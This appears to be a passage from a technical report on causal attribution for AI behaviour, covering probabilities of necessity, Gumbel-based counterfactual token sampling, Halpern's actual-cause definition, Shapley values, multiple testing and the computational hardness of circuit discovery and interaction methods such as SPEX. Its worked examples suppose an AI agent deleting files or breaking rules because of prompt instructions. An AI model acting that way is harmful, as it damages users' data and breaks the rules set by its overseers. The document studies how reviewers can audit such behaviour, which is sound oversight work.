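A reviewer who doubts monotonicity can still narrow the range if she knows more about the tasks. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows it using partial knowledge of how the variables influence one another, and a record of task difficulty can also help. Suppose a quarter of the tasks are hard. With the warning, the agent breaks a rule in 96 percent of hard tasks and 8 percent of easy ones. Without the warning, it breaks a rule in 40 percent of hard tasks and no easy ones. The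 overall rates are still 30 and 10 percent. But only 60 percent of hard tasks go well without the warning, so the warning can't be responsible for violations in more than 60 percent of hard tasks. Averaging the bounds over both kinds of task puts PN between 67 and 70 percent.

Logs can add information that an experiment lacks. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, compared with 14 of 1,000 who don't. In records of patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The trial alone gives an attributable fraction of 12.5 percent, but combining it with the records gives a probability of necessity (PN) of 100 percent. At the trial's untreated death rate, 28 of the 2,000 patients in the records would have died if none had taken the drug. The non-users already account for 28 deaths, so both users who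 died would have lived without the drug.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers, and the conclusion is fragile. One more death among the trial's untreated patients would lower the bound on PN from 100 percent to zero. A company that combines its logs with an experiment needs very large samples to draw such a conclusion about one case.

For rare outcomes, an experiment may be enough. If an agent deletes files in 1 task in 10,000 without a certain prompt and in half of all tasks with it, the prompt's PN is at least 99.98 percent. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, therefore explain rare events using only probabilities under intervention. They adopt the score

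1 − log P(bad | do(X=1)) / log P(bad)

which is 1 if the cause makes the outcome certain and 0 if it leaves the probability unchanged. If the prompt is so rare that deletions overall remain at about 1 in 10,000, its score is 0.92.

One of their examples also shows why necessity alone makes a poor explanation. In a chain of four events, each can happen only if the one before it did, so the first three are all necessary for the fourth. The first has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second always follows the first, the third follows the second 1 time in 1,000, and the fourth follows the third 1 time in 100. Haghighat and Janzing single out the first and third, because the second was certain to happen once the first had.

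### The same run of a model that samples

The bounds assume that each task has a fixed outcome with the warning and a fixed outcome without it. Tian and Pearl think this is reasonable for patients, whose genes stay the same, but not for systems with intrinsic, memoryless randomness. A language model's random draws come from a computer program, so whether the assumption is reasonable for the model depends on whether the reviewer reuses the same draws.

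Suppose the agent decides by generating one token (a word or piece of a word), either "delete" or "keep". The probability of "delete" is 30 percent with the warning and 10 percent without it. If the reviewer removes the warning and samples again, the agent keeps the files 90 percent of the time.

She could instead reuse the original draw. Say the program draws a number between 0 and 1, and the agent deletes the files if the number is below the probability of "delete". Since the agent deleted them with the warning, the number was below 0.3. Without the warning, the same number leads to deletion only if it is below 0.1, so the chance that the files would have survived is two thirds. But another program could delete the files when the number is below 0.3 with the warning and above 0.9 without it. The deletion rates would be the same, but the files would certainly have survived without the warning.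 *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that two models can agree under every intervention and still differ in their counterfactuals.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, deal with this by specifying the sampler. For each possible token t with probability p_t, the program draws a random number u_t from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and it outputs the token with the largest value of

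log p_t + u_t

This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To generate a counterfactual, the program recomputes the probabilities for the changed text and adds the same random numbers as before. The original token then stays unless another token has become more likely relative to it. For example, if the sampler chose "A" over "B" when their probabilities were 60 and 40 percent, it will also choose "A" at 70 and 30. With only two tokens, as in the deleted-files case, this sampler gives two thirds.

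If the reviewer has edited the middle of a reply, restarting the model with the same random seed doesn't give the later tokens their original random draws. The program would use its first draw on the first new token, but the original run used that draw on the reply's first token. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random number generator at every step.

In one test, Meta's model Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random draws, the story diverged after a few words. When they reused the original draws, it stayed the same for a while, but then Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Changing the name was enough to alter the ending of that run. A reviewer who wants to know whether stories about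 Maeve generally end better than stories about Lyra would need many stories, which could be generated with new draws.

Reusing random draws can still reduce the number of samples needed to estimate an average. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares different models using the same source of randomness and reaches the same conclusions on benchmarks with up to 75 percent fewer samples. Comparing two prompts this way should also reduce the noise.

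A reviewer can't recover the exact random draws from the text alone, but if she can run the model, she can sample draws that would have produced that text. Ravfogel and colleagues did this to study an edit meant to make GPT2-XL, an older model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and generated what the edited model would have written with the same draws. Only 54.6 percent of the new sentences put the Louvre in Rome, and the rest still put it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

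Beckers, who prefers fresh draws, objects that the Gumbel method does not describe how a language model literally works or how its makers intend it to work. The method assumes somebody could replace the sampler without changing the model, and it represents a random process as a deterministic one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method's bias towards the actual output applies to every token. That could preserve an agent's wording rather than the decision the reviewer cares about.

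Fresh sampling can make an irrelevant detail of the prompt seem to have caused the outcome. Suppose the reviewer deletes a comma that has no effect on the agent, so the probability of "delete" stays at 30 percent. With fresh draws, the files survive 70 percent of the time, which makes the comma seem necessary for their loss, whereas with the old draws they are always lost. A reviewer who uses fresh draws should therefore also re-run the original prompt to see how often the outcome changes without any edit. For the contradictory instructions, with rates of 30 and 20 percent, fresh sampling gives an 80 percent chance that the violation would not have happened, while the Gumbel method gives 33 percent. These figures fall on opposite sides of the civil court's threshold, so anyone who reports such a probability needs to say whether the draws were reused or fresh.

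### Imagining how the change came about

The discussion so far has treated the change as an intervention, which leaves the causes of the changed thing as they were. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023) formalise an alternative that keeps the causal laws intact and changes the earlier circumstances. For example, if a refused applicant had earned more, perhaps she would also have had more experience, which a lender might value separately from income.

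Their example has three variables, which could stand for an applicant's experience X, income Y and credit limit Z, in arbitrary units:

X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z

The U terms are background circumstances. The observed values are X=1 for experience, Y=2 for income and Z=2 for the credit limit, so U_X=1, U_Y=1 and U_Z=−1. What would the credit limit have been with an income of 3? An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z is 3. Backtracking requires an explanation for the higher income. If the increase comes entirely from U_Y, Z is again 3. If it comes entirely from more experience, X is 2 and Z is 4. If each contributes half, Z is 3.5.

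Backtracking therefore gives no single answer until someone specifies which earlier circumstances count as most similar to the actual ones. But psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings depending on context, so an applicant may read a statement about an edited form as one about a different career.

### Alice and the credit check

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks credit only for men and refuses everyone else outright. A man gets the loan if he passes the check. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies and is refused. The bank never looked at her credit, so it seems clear that it refused her because she is a woman.

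Under the "but for" test that civil courts use, a fact is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works for Bob, a man with bad credit, who would have got the loan if his credit had been good. It fails for Alice, a woman with bad credit. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and refuse her. If her credit were good, the bank would still refuse her because she is a woman. Neither her sex nor her credit passes the test, although the bank had no other reason to refuse her.

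A broader version of the test allows sets of causes. Changing both Alice's gender and her credit would get her the loan, but changing either one alone would not, so the two count as a joint cause. However, this gives her credit the same standing as her gender, even though nobody looked at her credit.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern had already proposed a definition that separates them. Under Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a fact or set of facts X=x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

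1. X=x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep their actual values, changing X would prevent the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X=x meets the first two conditions.

The third condition keeps out irrelevant facts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too. Any single fact that passes the "but for" test is a cause under this definition, because the set of other variables can be empty.

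In Alice's case, the variable to hold fixed is whether the applicant failed a credit check. She did not, since she never had one.

| Change | Failed-check variable | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gender to male | Free to change | Refused |
| Credit to good | Free to change | Refused |
| Both | Free to change | Granted |
| Gender to male | Held at "did not fail" | Granted |
| Credit to good | Held at "did not fail" | Refused |

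Gender is therefore an actual cause by itself, and no choice of variables to hold fixed makes credit one.

The fourth row describes a man with bad credit who did not fail his check. This could never happen at this bank, so the row is useless as advice to Alice, who needs to know that changing one fact won't get her the loan. But it fits what the bank did, because her credit could have affected the decision only through a failed check, and there was none.

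Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency can't make this distinction, because they let the check respond to the change. In a version with some randomness, the bank checks 20 percent of women and 90 percent of men. A woman who passes gets the loan 90 percent of the time, and a man who fails gets it 5 percent of the time. Women with good credit therefore get the loan 18 percent of the time, and men with bad credit get it 4.5 percent of the time. A reviewer who changes one fact about Alice and lets everything else follow would conclude that her credit mattered more than her gender. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a graded measure, probabilistic causal impact, that also holds variables such as the failed check fixed.

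### Preemption and overdetermination

Alice's case is an example of preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and keeps a second, sufficient cause from acting. In a standard example from philosophy that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is accurate, so the bottle would have broken a moment later even if Suzy hadn't thrown. But Billy's rock doesn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's is not, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws.

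If both rocks had hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break the bottle, the breakage would be overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough on their own and none kept another from acting. Under Halpern's definition, the two throws together would be the cause, and each throw would be part of it.

An agent might have access to two instructions, each enough to make it delete a folder. If the agent weighs both before acting, the deletion is overdetermined. If it obeys the first and never opens the file containing the second, the first preempts the second. In both cases, removing only one instruction doesn't prevent the deletion, much as disabling part of a network may not change its output because a backup component takes over. Preventing the deletion therefore requires removing both instructions. To find out which one was responsible, an investigator needs a record of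 what the agent did before deleting the folder.

### Does the verdict depend on the model?

Critics object that the verdict can depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the model of the rock-throwers includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and their throws are a joint cause. The analyst can separate them only by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, the rule "lend only to men with good credit" correctly describes every decision the bank makes, but if the model leaves out the failed check, gender and credit become a joint cause of Alice's rejection.

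A second bank might check everyone's credit first and then turn away the women who pass. It would make the same decisions as the first bank, but under Halpern's definition, Alice's bad credit would be the cause of her refusal there. A reviewer could not tell the two banks apart by editing application forms, however many she tried.

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the analyst allows. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If the model allows Julie to give nothing, her dose passes the "but for" test and Jane's is no part of the cause. If it allows Julie only a half or a whole dose, changing either woman's dose alone still leaves Bob dead, and both doses become part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why the status of Jane's dose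 should depend on what Julie might have done. He would count anything that contributes to the outcome as a cause unless there is independent evidence that something preempted it.

One reply is to add variables until the model reflects the relevant asymmetry, as with the rocks. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern concedes that the equations alone don't settle what caused what, and he adds assumptions about what normally happens. An analyst could then argue that giving no poison is the normal alternative and belongs in any model of Julie's choices. This would settle which model to use, though it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks Jane contributed to the death. By 2015, Halpern had found that these repairs were not always satisfactory. He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one, and that the best anyone can do is show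 that it is useful.

The objection is less serious for a bank with written procedures, because an auditor can look up whether the bank checked Alice's credit, and a model that omits this fact is incomplete. A neural network that makes the same decisions has no line of code for a failed check. Until the reviewer shows that some part of the network does that job, the network's decisions are consistent with both banks' procedures.

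## Why many candidate causes make the answer hard to read

Alice's refusal involved her gender, her credit and one credit check, so a table of five rows could explain it. An agent's instructions can run to hundreds of sentences, and a neural network can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. As candidate causes multiply, the reviewer has too many combinations to test, the effect of any single cause can shrink to nothing, chance produces more false findings, and even a correct answer may be too long to read. Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse.

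### Too many combinations

A reviewer who suspects 20 sentences in a prompt can remove each one in turn and rerun the model 20 times. But if the effect of one sentence can depend on whether another is present, she has to consider every combination. Each sentence is either in or out, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions of the prompt. At one second per run, testing them all would take about 12 days, and with 30 sentences it would take about 34 years.

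She could test only pairs, but 10,000 candidates form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, which would take 19 months at one second per run. There are about 167 billion triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) say in *SPEX* that earlier methods for scoring interactions can handle up to about 20 inputs, because they list every combination up to a chosen size.

Halpern's test for an actual cause takes even more work, because the reviewer must also choose which other variables to hold fixed. Eight candidate causes can form 255 non-empty sets. If she also holds fixed a non-empty set drawn from eight other variables, there are 255 × 255 = 65,025 combinations to try.

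### Single effects that vanish

Suppose a network gives a harmful reply whenever at least 600 of a certain 1,000 components are active, and in one run all 1,000 are. Switching off any one component leaves 999 active, so testing them one at a time shows no effect. The harmful reply persists until 401 components are switched off at once, which leaves only 599 active.

This is overdetermination on a large scale. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who look for causes inside networks by changing one thing at a time will systematically miss such causes.

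The reviewer can easily find 401 components to switch off, because any 401 will do, but it is harder to know what to report. Under Halpern's definition, every set of 401 is a cause of the reply, and the number of these sets has 291 digits. If she reports only the set she happened to try, her readers may think those components are special.

Shapley values avoid this by treating the components alike. If somebody switches them on in a random order, the reply appears when the 600th comes on. Each component is equally likely to be the 600th, so each gets a value of 1/1,000. But each would also get 1/1,000 if the reply needed all 1,000 components, in which case switching off any one would prevent it, or if any one component were enough to produce it. The reviewer therefore can't tell from the values how many components she has to switch off to prevent the reply.

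In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed a "degree of responsibility" for candidate causes. As Urbaniak and colleagues describe it, a candidate's responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate. In the example, k is 400, so each component's responsibility is 1/401, or about 0.0025. If the reply needed all 1,000 components, k would be 0 and each component's responsibility would be 1.

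Averages can also hide a cause. Suppose an agent breaks a rule when exactly one of two instructions is present, because each is misleading without the other, but follows the rule when both or neither are present (an "exclusive-or" pattern). If each instruction is independently present in half the tasks, the agent breaks the rule in 50 percent of tasks with the first instruction and 50 percent of tasks without it, and the same holds for the second. Each instruction's average causal effect is zero, although the two together completely determine whether the agent breaks the rule.

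A reviewer who re-runs individual tasks would notice the effects here, because adding or removing either instruction changes the result every time. The effects cancel only because the tasks are evenly balanced. If the second instruction were present in 70 percent of tasks, adding the first would cut the violation rate from 70 to 30 percent.

### Chance findings

Suppose a reviewer tests 10,000 candidate causes on an agent that chooses its words partly at random, and none of them has any effect. At the conventional 5 percent significance threshold, each has a 5 percent chance of seeming to matter, so she can expect about 500 false findings. If she also tests 50 candidates that do matter, and her test detects 80 percent of them, she can expect about 540 findings, of which 40 are real, but she can't tell which from the test results alone.

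Rare outcomes make this expensive to fix. Say the agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of ordinary runs and a real cause raises this to 2 percent. The number of runs the reviewer needs in each group, with and without the cause, is roughly

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the two rates, z_α depends on the threshold and z_β on the chance of catching a real effect (the test's power). For a threshold of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, so n is about 2,300.

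The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false finding at 5 percent or less. With 10,000 tests, the threshold drops to 0.0005 percent, z_α rises to about 4.57, and n rises to about 8,600 runs per group. If the reviewer applied the correction but kept 2,300 runs per group, she would find only about 2 of the 50 real causes.

Every comparison can use the same baseline group, but each candidate needs its own group, which comes to about 86 million runs. The total is this large mainly because there are so many candidates. Testing all 50 million pairs would require 700 billion runs, even though the correction would raise n, the number of runs per group, only to about 14,000.

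Screening first and confirming later takes fewer runs. The reviewer could test all 10,000 candidates with 2,300 runs each and no correction, then use fresh runs to retest the 540 or so that pass, correcting for 540 tests. The second round needs about 6,700 runs per candidate, so the total falls from 86 million to about 27 million runs. But a real cause now has to pass twice, so she would find about 32 of the 50 real causes instead of 40.

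The correction for multiple tests has to count every test the reviewer ran, including those she doesn't report. Someone who tries 200 rewordings of a prompt and publishes the one that reduced violations has run 200 tests. If the model is deterministic, a difference between two runs can't be due to chance, so a conclusion about a single input needs no correction. The correction is needed again when the reviewer uses a sample of inputs to draw a conclusion about others.

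### Answers too long to use

Even a correct list of 10,000 effects would take about 28 hours to read at ten seconds per entry. Showing only the largest effects helps if a few of them dominate. But when 1,000 components each have a Shapley value of 0.001, any "top ten" covers only 1 percent of the outcome, and the choice of those ten is arbitrary.

The list of causes gets longer if it also has to include what produced them. Mueller discusses an earlier study of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The study found an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but its diagram showed nothing leading to that feature, because the search had kept only components that affected the model's final output. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activity as the outcome and found a chain running from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors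 of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

The new diagram explains more, but it also includes features that respond to numbers inside citations. Mueller doubts that these features are informative about counting in general, since the test sentences happened to contain many citations. If he had traced every such local dependence, the diagram would have been too long to interpret.

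Shortening an explanation by joining the first cause to the last effect can make it wrong, even if each step in between is correct. In an example Mueller takes from a philosopher, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been fine. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks, where many paths usually connect one part to another. A reviewer who wants to skip the middle of a chain therefore has to test directly whether the last effect depends on the first cause.

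How much detail to keep depends on the purpose. Mueller thinks someone editing or pruning a model may need only the components that directly affect its output, but someone predicting its behavior on new inputs needs at least some of the intermediate steps.

### Hard in the worst case

Faster computers give limited help because, for several of these questions, computer scientists have proved that no shortcut is likely to work for every model.

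A reviewer can check a proposed set of variables to hold fixed in Halpern's test with a single re-run, but finding a suitable set may require searching through every possible set. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called NP, and the hardest of them are called NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the case's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

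Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz analysed an early version of the definition of actual cause in *Complexity results for structure-based causality* (2002). Urbaniak and colleagues cite the paper for the definition's intractability. Halpern's 2015 version is easier to compute than its predecessors, but deciding whether a single fact is a cause is still NP-complete.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for a different reason. They add up to the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, so a fast way to compute them would also be a fast way to compute the average. For a network that outputs yes or no from a set of on-off inputs, computing the average amounts to counting how many input combinations produce a yes, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Exact values are easier to compute for simple models, such as linear models, where each input's value follows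 directly from its coefficient.

Software can estimate Shapley values by trying random orders instead of all of them, but small values need many samples. Estimating a value of 0.001 to within about 10 percent would take around 100,000 random orders.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find "circuits", sets of neurons that account for some behaviour, in multi-layer perceptrons. These are simple networks that also form part of the larger networks behind language models. One problem is to find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Others are to find a small set of neurons that changes the output when switched off, or when its activity is replaced with values from another run. For a single input or a known list of inputs, these problems are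 NP-complete.

The first problem becomes harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can look right on a test set and fail elsewhere. They also prove that, under standard assumptions in the field, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow.

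An easier version of the problem can be solved quickly. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit "quasi-minimal" if it reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. One can find such a circuit by deleting neurons one by one until the behaviour breaks, then putting the last one back. In the example of 1,000 components, this leaves 600, and the reply now depends on the one that was put back. But a different order of deletion would leave a different 600. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time when doing so changes the behaviour little, has succeeded because it solves this easier problem.

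Checking that a behaviour has backups, so that no small group of neurons can break it, is hard in general but manageable if the reviewer has only a few candidate neurons. Ten candidates have 1,024 subsets, whatever the size of the network.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no fast method works on every model, but a particular model may be much easier. For example, symmetry gives the Shapley values of the 1,000 components without any search. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the problem easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. For problems that concern a single input, they suggest translating the problem for existing programs that often solve large NP-complete problems in practice.

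### Sampling sets of causes

Urbaniak and colleagues designed their graded measure, probabilistic causal impact, to avoid the exhaustive search. It measures how often a dependence appears when a computer randomly picks which variables to hold fixed, rather than looking for one set that reveals a dependence.

In the version they tested against Halpern's definition, each draw has four steps:

1. Pick a small random set of candidate causes to change.
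2. Pick a random set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model with the candidates changed and again with them unchanged, using the same random draws.
4. Record whether the outcome differed.

A candidate's score is the share of its draws in which the outcome differed. The full measure also raises the score when keeping the candidate unchanged preserves the outcome.

An average can distinguish cases that the original definition treats alike. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone dropping a lit match beside a petrol pump and starting a fire. In another version, the person is two hundred feet away, but the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump. The original definition counts dropping the match as an actual cause in both versions. The average score is lower in the second if the analyst gives little weight to freak circumstances like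 the squirrel. This fits the intuition that the second person is less to blame.

A test of how far sampling would scale used copies of the story in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Each copy adds four variables, two for the throws and two for whose rock breaks the bottle, and one more variable records whether every bottle broke. The correct answer is known for each bottle. Sampling and exact search each had an hour on inexpensive hardware. Exact search timed out at four bottles, or 17 variables, where it had to search the 65,025 combinations calculated above. Each further bottle multiplies that number by about 16, so a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about two more bottles.

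Sampling continued up to between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings. The versions that held other variables fixed identified the right thrower more than 85 percent of the time up to 73 to 89 variables, then gradually got worse. Guessing would be right half the time, since there are only two throwers per bottle. With the same number of samples, accuracy averaged 94 percent when other variables were held fixed and 86 percent when they were not.

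Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that the test suited their method. The bottles don't affect one another, all the variables are binary, and if holding some set of variables fixed reveals the cause, so does holding any larger set fixed. The last point matters most, because it meant the method could find the answer without finding one exact set.

In the worst case, finding a rare dependence by random sampling takes about as many trials as exhaustive search. If holding variables fixed reveals the dependence for only one of the 2²⁰ subsets of 20 variables, random sampling needs about a million draws on average. It needs far fewer when most variables are irrelevant. If 15 of the 20 make no difference whether held fixed or not, one draw in 32 will succeed on average.

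Most of their runs also changed no more than four candidates at a time. With that limit, all 1,000 components in the earlier example would score zero, because four changes leave 996 active. The analyst can raise the limit, but she would need to suspect that hundreds of components were acting together.

The measure can handle outcomes that come in degrees. In a simulated epidemic, a lockdown alone had an 84 percent chance of producing a particular undesired pattern of infections, and a mask mandate alone had an 81 percent chance. With both in force, the lockdown scored 0.97 and the mandate 0.49, because masks add little in that simulation once people are locked down. The lockdown also scored higher in 18 of 20 variations. These scores agree with Urbaniak and colleagues' interpretation of their own simulation, but there was no exact answer to compare them with.

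All of this requires a causal model that can simulate what would have happened. If the model is wrong, the scores will be wrong, and a reader can't tell from the scores alone. The analyst also chooses how to weight the sets and the alternative values, and Urbaniak and colleagues warn that a bad choice can change the ranking without any visible sign.

### Changing everything at once

A reviewer can use far fewer runs by varying all the candidates together. For each run, she flips a coin for every candidate to decide whether to include it. She then compares the runs that included a candidate with those that didn't. With 17,200 runs, each of 10,000 candidates is included in about 8,600 and left out of the rest. If the rates of 1 and 2 percent still hold in these mixed runs, they can replace the 86 million runs calculated earlier.

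An investigator who switches many components on and off at random learns each one's average effect while the others also vary. This may differ greatly from its effect in the run she wants to explain. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply when at least 600 of 1,000 components are active. If each component has a 50 percent chance of being active, about 500 will be active in a typical run, and fewer than one run in a billion will reach 600, so she will almost certainly see no harmful replies. If each has a 60 percent chance, the total will often be close to the threshold, and each component will raise the chance of the reply by about 2.6 percentage points. She would have to know to choose 60 percent, and even then she would need about 12,000 runs to detect an effect of that size reliably, before correcting for the number of tests.

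Comparing averages also misses the exclusive-or. Kang and colleagues give a more ordinary example, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A method that scores each word separately gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, though the two words are positive only in combination. Masking "never" (replacing it with a blank) turns the review negative.

The usual way to analyse such runs is LASSO, which fits a linear formula that adds up one number per input and sets the unimportant numbers to zero. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such formulas predict a model's output on new, randomly masked versions of the same text or image. With more runs, the linear formula stopped improving, while a formula that included interactions between inputs kept improving.

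### Assuming that few interactions matter

There are far too many possible interactions to measure them all, but most may be negligible. SPEX relies on this. It writes the model's output for one input as a sum over sets of words:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

Here S is the set of words the reviewer has masked, T runs over every possible set of words, |S∩T| is the number of words in both, and F(T) is the strength of the interaction among the words in T. For the exclusive-or, F is 0.5 for the empty set, zero for each instruction alone and −0.5 for the pair, so the cause that averages couldn't detect now appears as a single large number.

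SPEX tests carefully chosen groups of masking patterns to find the large values of F without listing all the sets. Each group gives only sums of many F values, but if only a few F values are large, many sums will contain just one of them. SPEX then changes the patterns in known ways and checks whether the sign of that large value flips, which reveals the words in its set. This is similar to reading a message sent over a noisy line, and Kang and colleagues use an error-correcting code from telecommunications to do it.

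Butler and colleagues estimated that finding interactions of up to five inputs in a text with 100 inputs takes about 20,000 runs, out of about 79 million possible interactions. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to texts with around 1,000 inputs. Its formulas were up to 20 percent better at reproducing the model's outputs than methods that score inputs separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences people had marked as containing the answer.

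Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake. In an altered version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got the question wrong 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found that a combination of four words (both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever") pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but they would need other altered puzzles to test it.

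ProxySPEX cuts the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that when a group of words interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Butler and colleagues observed this pattern in 20 samples from a review-rating task and an image-captioning task, where the average overlap was above 80 percent. The method masks words at random, trains decision trees to imitate the model's responses, and extracts the interactions from the trees. For one input, about 200 interactions described the trees' predictions almost as well as the full set did.

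The assumption fails for a pattern like the exclusive-or, where two inputs matter together but neither matters alone. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their trees do worse when interactions are few but lack this layered structure. SPEX does not have this weakness, but it can fail if many interactions matter. Neither method would be much use for the 1,000 components. ProxySPEX's random masks and SPEX's patterns both leave about half the inputs in place on average, so the harmful reply would almost never appear.

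A formula that predicts outputs well on masked text can still be a poor guide to ordinary edits, because users don't write texts with half the words missing. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotations, because people marked a flat list of relevant text, while SPEX reports logical combinations. Even 200 interactions are a lot to read, and Kang and colleagues say that going through them by hand can be slow.

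### Grouping causes and using gradients

Grouping the candidates shortens both the search and the answer. Suppose the reviewer divides the 1,000 components into ten groups of 100. There are only 1,024 ways to switch the groups on and off, so she can test them all. She would find that the reply needs six groups and that any six will do, which is a complete explanation short enough to fit in one sentence.

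Testing components in groups works when the components are interchangeable. In a real network, a group might contain one component that promotes a harmful reply and another that prevents it, and switching off both could show no effect. The reviewer can split a group that has an effect and test the halves, but she has little reason to split a group that seems to have none. Useful groups should also correspond to concepts people can name. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using such intermediate concepts to search for circuits, but someone first has to establish that the network uses them.

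Gradients make separate runs unnecessary. A component's gradient measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in that component, and a computer can calculate the gradients for all components in about the time of a few ordinary runs. The reviewer then multiplies each gradient by the size of the change she is considering. This assumes that the output responds in proportion to the size of the change. With 1,000 components active and a threshold of 600, a tiny change doesn't change the output, so every gradient is zero.

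A gradient also depends on the units of measurement. Urbaniak and colleagues built a model that sets a credit limit mostly by the applicant's age, with a small adjustment for the time of day. When they measured time in hours, the gradient ranked time of day above age for most applicants. When they switched to minutes, the gradient for time became 60 times smaller and its advantage over age almost disappeared. Their own measure ranked age first with either unit.

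Integrated gradients, which add up the responses along a path from one state to another, partly solve the threshold problem. In a smooth version of the example, a path from all components off to all on would cross the threshold, and each component would get 0.001. This is the same as the Shapley value, so it would have the same drawback.

Researchers looking for circuits have had to trade off accuracy against computation. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues write in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that earlier automated methods rely on either inefficient search or inaccurate approximations. They propose choosing the connections by solving a single optimisation problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead infers connections by regression on the network's internal activity, and compares the computation required with that of a leading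 method based on integrated gradients. The regression's computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network it includes, so whether it needs less than the other method depends on how many places the reviewer wants to study. The order of the layers determines the direction of each connection, but if she leaves out a place that influences two others, those two may appear connected when they aren't.

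### How far this is from a large model

The sizes that these methods have reached are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Method | What it searched | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for actual causes (Urbaniak and colleagues) | Variables in copies of the rock-throwing story | Timed out at 17 |
| Probabilistic causal impact (Urbaniak and colleagues) | The same | 73–145, with over 85% correct up to 73–89 |
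| Earlier interaction scores, as reported by Kang and colleagues | Inputs | About 20 |
| SPEX (Kang and colleagues) | Words or sentences in one text | About 1,000 |
| ProxySPEX inside a network (Butler and colleagues) | Attention heads in three layers | 96 |

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information between positions in a text. Butler and colleagues studied them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered multiple-choice questions on American history. They switched off heads in three layers at a time, at the beginning, middle and end of the network. For a given share of heads removed, the model stayed more accurate when they chose the heads by taking interactions between them into account than when they scored each head separately. Interactions within a layer mattered more towards the end of the network.

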